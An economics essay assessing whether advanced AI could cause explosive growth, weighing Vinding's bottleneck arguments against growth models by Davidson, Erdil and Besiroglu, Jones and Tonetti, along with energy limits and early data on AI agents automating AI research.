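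The prediction that followed from these reasons has failed so far. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Index points aren't percentages, so they can't be converted directly into the relative growth Vinding had in mind, but the figures show no sign of a slowdown.

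His one numerical forecast has been more accurate. He put the probability that US or world output would more than double by 2027 at less than 10%. Doubling in the four years from the start of 2023 takes growth of about 19% a year, and actual growth was about 2 to 4%. He was right, but he deserves only a little credit, since even Roodman's model did not imply a doubling so soon.

### Building more computers instead of better ones

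Most of Vinding's argument about hardware concerns how good each computer can become. In the discussion of his 2022 essay, a critic objected that this hardly matters because the number of computers would explode, with far more chip factories and mines, and software would improve rapidly. If society can build 100 times as many chips, for example, it doesn't need each one to be 100 times better.

Vinding replied that he doubted this kind of expansion too. He wrote that it is possible in theory, but that better efficiency has made past expansion affordable. When chips stop improving, each further increase in computing power costs more than people are used to. Efficiency gains have also driven growth in general, so without them the money available for investment grows more slowly.

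According to recent figures, the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, and the computing power each dollar buys is growing 1.49 times a year. Spending must therefore be growing roughly 1.7 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), so buying more chips contributes somewhat more than better chips do. If investment starts at $1 trillion a year, companies would have to invest about $5 trillion a year after three years to keep computing power growing at the same rate. If chips stopped getting better, they would have to invest almost $16 trillion, or more than an eighth of what the world now produces in a year. Vinding's point about cost is right, and it applies even if chips keep improving, though a few years later. Epoch AI likewise concludes that a faster build-out would require "dramatic economic changes".

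The critic replied that the cost looks prohibitive only because today's economy has to pay it. Raising and training a skilled worker takes about 20 years, while a factory might produce a skilled robot in days. If robots can build factories and more robots, output grows along with the investment. The critic counted this as a huge gain in efficiency, even if chips never improve again.

Vinding agreed that machines would overtake people at more and more tasks, but expected this to happen gradually, as it has for decades. Machines already lift most heavy loads and do nearly all calculation, yet economic growth has fallen. The number of robots in use was rising by about 12% a year. If robots become the main workforce, their number keeps growing at 12%, and each new robot adds less to output than the one before, the economy will grow by less than 12% a year.

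The critic compared this to predicting the future of fusion power from the number of fusion plants today, arguing that people adopt a new technology much faster once it becomes better than the old one. AI chips offer some support for this. According to Epoch AI, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in a year, before growth settled to 2.5 times a year. The supercomputer list did not show this surge at all.

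However, AI investment is still less than 1% of world output. An industry that small can grow very fast by drawing workers, electricity and money from the rest of the economy. The economy as a whole cannot do this, so the boom in chips is evidence that one kind of hardware can expand explosively, but much weaker evidence that everything else can.

Construction also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that companies need about two years to build a data center that uses a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as a million American homes. At Davidson's threshold of 30% growth a year, the economy would double in 2.6 years, so builders could just about keep up at today's speed. To keep up with Hanson's monthly doublings, they would have to finish such a data center in weeks.

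## Could AI overcome scarcer ideas and physical limits?

Vinding's essay also argues that growth may be slow even with more computers, because new ideas take more and more work to find and some machines are already close to the best that physics allows.

### How much harder ideas are to find

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, the rate of technological progress per unit of research effort, halved every 13 years in the US economy as a whole. They measured progress by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. To keep income per person growing at a constant rate, the United States therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years, a 32-fold increase over 65 years.

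They found the same pattern in individual industries. Research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold over about 50 years, while transistor density kept growing at about the same rate. Returns to research diminished far more steeply for corn and soybeans.

The figure for the whole economy is based on total factor productivity, which is what remains after economists subtract everything they can measure, so it mixes new technology with the quality of laws and institutions. If regulation became more burdensome, research productivity would appear to fall even if scientists found as many good ideas as before. This mixing may exaggerate the decline, but it can't explain the results for chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly.

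### If output can buy researchers

Davidson accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. But if AI systems can replace people in both production and research, the old feedback loop between output and ideas could restart, with output used to build more AI systems instead of supporting larger families.

Whether this loop outruns the growing difficulty of research depends on two numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a model in which

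Y = A·K^α

Y is output and A is the level of technology. K is everything society can make more of, including machines and AI workers, and α measures the returns to K. Doubling K doubles output if α is 1, but raises it by only 41% if α is 0.5. Doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r, where r measures the returns to research. Based on Bloom and colleagues, r is about 0.32 for the US economy, so doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%.

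If society doubles both K and its research effort, output is multiplied by 2^α × 2^r, or 2^(α + r). If α + r equals 1, output doubles too and growth stays steady. If α + r is above 1, output more than doubles, so people can reinvest more relative to what they already own, and growth speeds up. With r at 0.32, growth speeds up if α is above 0.68.

In today's economy, α is only about 0.3, because human labor, which can't be built the way machines can, accounts for most of production. The sum is about 0.62, well below the threshold. If AI could do all human work, α would rise towards 1, since doubling every factory and worker should roughly double output. Land and other inputs in fixed supply would keep it somewhat lower.

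Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee an explosion soon. At α = 0.7, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.03, and the economy would have to double more than 100 times before growth rose from 3% to 30% a year. At α = 1, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2.5, and the same rise in growth would take roughly a dozen doublings of the economy, or about a century.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe a faster route to explosive growth that needs no new ideas, so scarcer ideas are no objection to it. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI workers cost that much and society invests at least 20% of its output in AI and machines, output grows by more than 30% a year even if technology doesn't improve. But the $15,000 covers only chips and electricity, not a robot body, and the estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain. Someone who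 doubts that AI will soon replace electricians and nurses has no reason to accept the argument.

Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They report that Davidson gave explosive growth at least a 10% chance overall, and a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

### Hammond's objections

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he objected that r would not stay at 0.32. As AI researchers became abundant, each extra one would contribute less, and r would drift towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

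This is a serious objection, because the estimate of 0.32 comes from a period in which research effort doubled only a few times, and an explosion would require many more doublings. If r did fall to zero, the feedback loop could no longer make growth accelerate. But Erdil and Besiroglu's faster route would not be affected, since it doesn't depend on research.

Hammond also argued that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in better ways of making pizza, but customers eventually get tired of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with making hamburgers. That is true, but the 0.32 figure should already include much of this effect, because it describes the whole American economy over decades in which people kept switching to new products.

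His third objection is that demand is limited. People are the final consumers, and even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day to drive. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, they would end up with something like China's ghost cities. This objection bears more on how long explosive growth could last than on whether it could start. Ten years of 30% growth would raise world output per person from about $14,000 to roughly $200,000, a little over twice the current American level, and most people could easily find uses for that.

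### One bottleneck or many

In 2022 Vinding suggested that these disagreements stem from different views about what limits economic and technological progress. Some people see human cognitive ability as by far the most important bottleneck, so they expect growth to explode once machines surpass people at enough cognitive tasks. Vinding thinks it is one bottleneck among many, alongside manufacturing equipment, energy supply and scientific instruments. On this view, growth continues roughly along existing trends even if AI surpasses people at every cognitive ability.

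Vinding's main evidence is that human brains have not grown in the last 20,000 years, and may have shrunk, while tools and institutions have improved enormously. He also argues that if all combustion engines or all telecommunications had vanished in 1950, growth would have turned negative and could not have resumed until people had rebuilt them, however clever they were.

The thought experiment shows that engines are necessary, but not that a shortage of engines limited growth in 1950. The historical argument is better but also incomplete, because although individual brains didn't improve, their number grew more than a thousandfold, and those people invented the tools. Davidson's feedback loop likewise requires more minds rather than better ones.

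Vinding's view is strongest against people who expect software alone to cause an explosion. It is weaker against Hanson, who also pictures a broad economy of many machines and industries but expects them all to grow very fast together.

### Why scarce tasks hold back output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), two economists at Stanford, have since modeled the idea of many bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, production consists of a long list of essential tasks. Machines can replace people within a task, but doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing too little of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much it does. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of one task can raise output without limit, but if σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks cap output.

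Suppose machines suddenly perform some tasks in unlimited quantities, and those tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three values of s.

| Share of work that becomes unlimited | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
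| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 | 8,000 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones got the same 19% gain in an article that summer, for AI that replaces all cognitive labor and thereby half of the economy's inputs. The article also notes that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year.

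These small gains depend on a low σ, and economists have not established its value. Jones and Tonetti assumed 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper and 0.2 in a later version. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Jones also co-wrote, uses 0.5 and notes that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### How slow is a slow explosion?

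The full model contains a version of Davidson's feedback loop, in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and automation makes further ideas easier to produce. Jones and Tonetti used the model to project growth under two assumptions. If automation continues as it has in American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

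Jones presented revised figures in slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The slower path is now 2.6% instead of 2.5%, and the faster one reaches 13% by 2040.

These results support Vinding's view that bottlenecks can delay an explosion for decades, even when machines improve quickly. They don't support his expectation that growth will keep declining, because growth rises in both simulations for at least the next 50 years. It eventually falls only if people can never automate some essential tasks, and then it drops to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work in the model.

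The two paths differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of a threshold like the one for α + r. In the March version, growth explodes when the corresponding number is above 1, and that number is 0.95 for ordinary automation and 2.06 for the computer-like case. The historical record therefore puts the economy just below the threshold, where small measurement errors matter a lot. One important measurement is rough, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate what share of a long list of tasks had been automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half as high, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

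In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The blogger predicts robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, the low elasticity no longer ties output to human labor. The argument does depend on whether people remain the weak links, but the 2030 date is doubtful. It rests largely on AI's progress at cognitive tasks, which the blogger assumes will carry over to jobs like rewiring an old building.

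Weak links can also coexist with very fast growth for a few years. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year, even without rapid advances in robotics. The scenario is not a forecast, and they give it no probability. Nearly all the extra growth comes from AI doing existing work. Faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a probable lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

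### Physical limits

If machines replaced human labor everywhere, the remaining bottlenecks would be physical. Vinding's examples were motors, pumps and solar panels, which can't become many times more efficient. A reader of his 2022 essay called such examples "seriously cherry picked". Some other processes are far from their physical limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, current heat pumps deliver about four units of heat per unit of electricity, while an ideal one could deliver about 30. A typical field turns about 0.1% of its sunlight into food, and crushing rock is about 1% efficient.

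Vinding replied that he had not meant his examples to represent all technologies. He added another, long-distance communication, which reached the speed of light many decades ago and can't repeat that gain in speed. He also pointed out that much room for growth doesn't imply fast growth. Engineers could in principle make the heat pump 7.5 times better, for example, but if that took a century, the improvement would average only 2% a year.

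Society can also grow its economy by building more machines and using more energy, not just by becoming more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. A rough calculation is possible for energy. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could grow 6,000-fold, or double between 12 and 13 times, before matching that amount. If energy use grew in proportion to output, the economy would reach this limit after about 290 years at 3% growth, 33 years at 30% growth, and one year at Hanson's monthly doublings.

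Growth would reach practical limits sooner, since nobody could cover the whole planet with solar panels. Still, the calculation suggests that energy doesn't rule out a decade or two of explosive growth. It also suggests that efficiency matters less than Vinding's essay implied, because making every machine twice as efficient would allow the economy only one more doubling.

### AI doing AI research

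The best current evidence about Davidson's loop comes from AI companies, which use their own systems for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

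One would expect that unevenness if weak links matter. Suppose a researcher spends half the day checking training runs and half writing inference code, and agents take over 79% of the first job and 25% of the second. About 48% of the original work remains, so the researcher can do roughly twice as much. If the agents then took over all the checking, 37.5% of the work would remain, and the researcher would still be less than three times as productive as at the start. These estimates overstate the gain because they leave out the time people spend finding and fixing the agents' failures.

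On the other hand, the overall success rate doubled in seven months, so a task that holds researchers back today may not do so for long. Jones argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, and machines are quickly taking over some of those in AI research. But OpenAI's figures don't measure how much faster whole projects finish, and they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

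AI research is also unusually easy to automate, since most of it happens on computers. Bloom and colleagues found some of the steepest diminishing returns in agriculture, where plant breeders would still have to wait for corn to grow even if they had many AI assistants.
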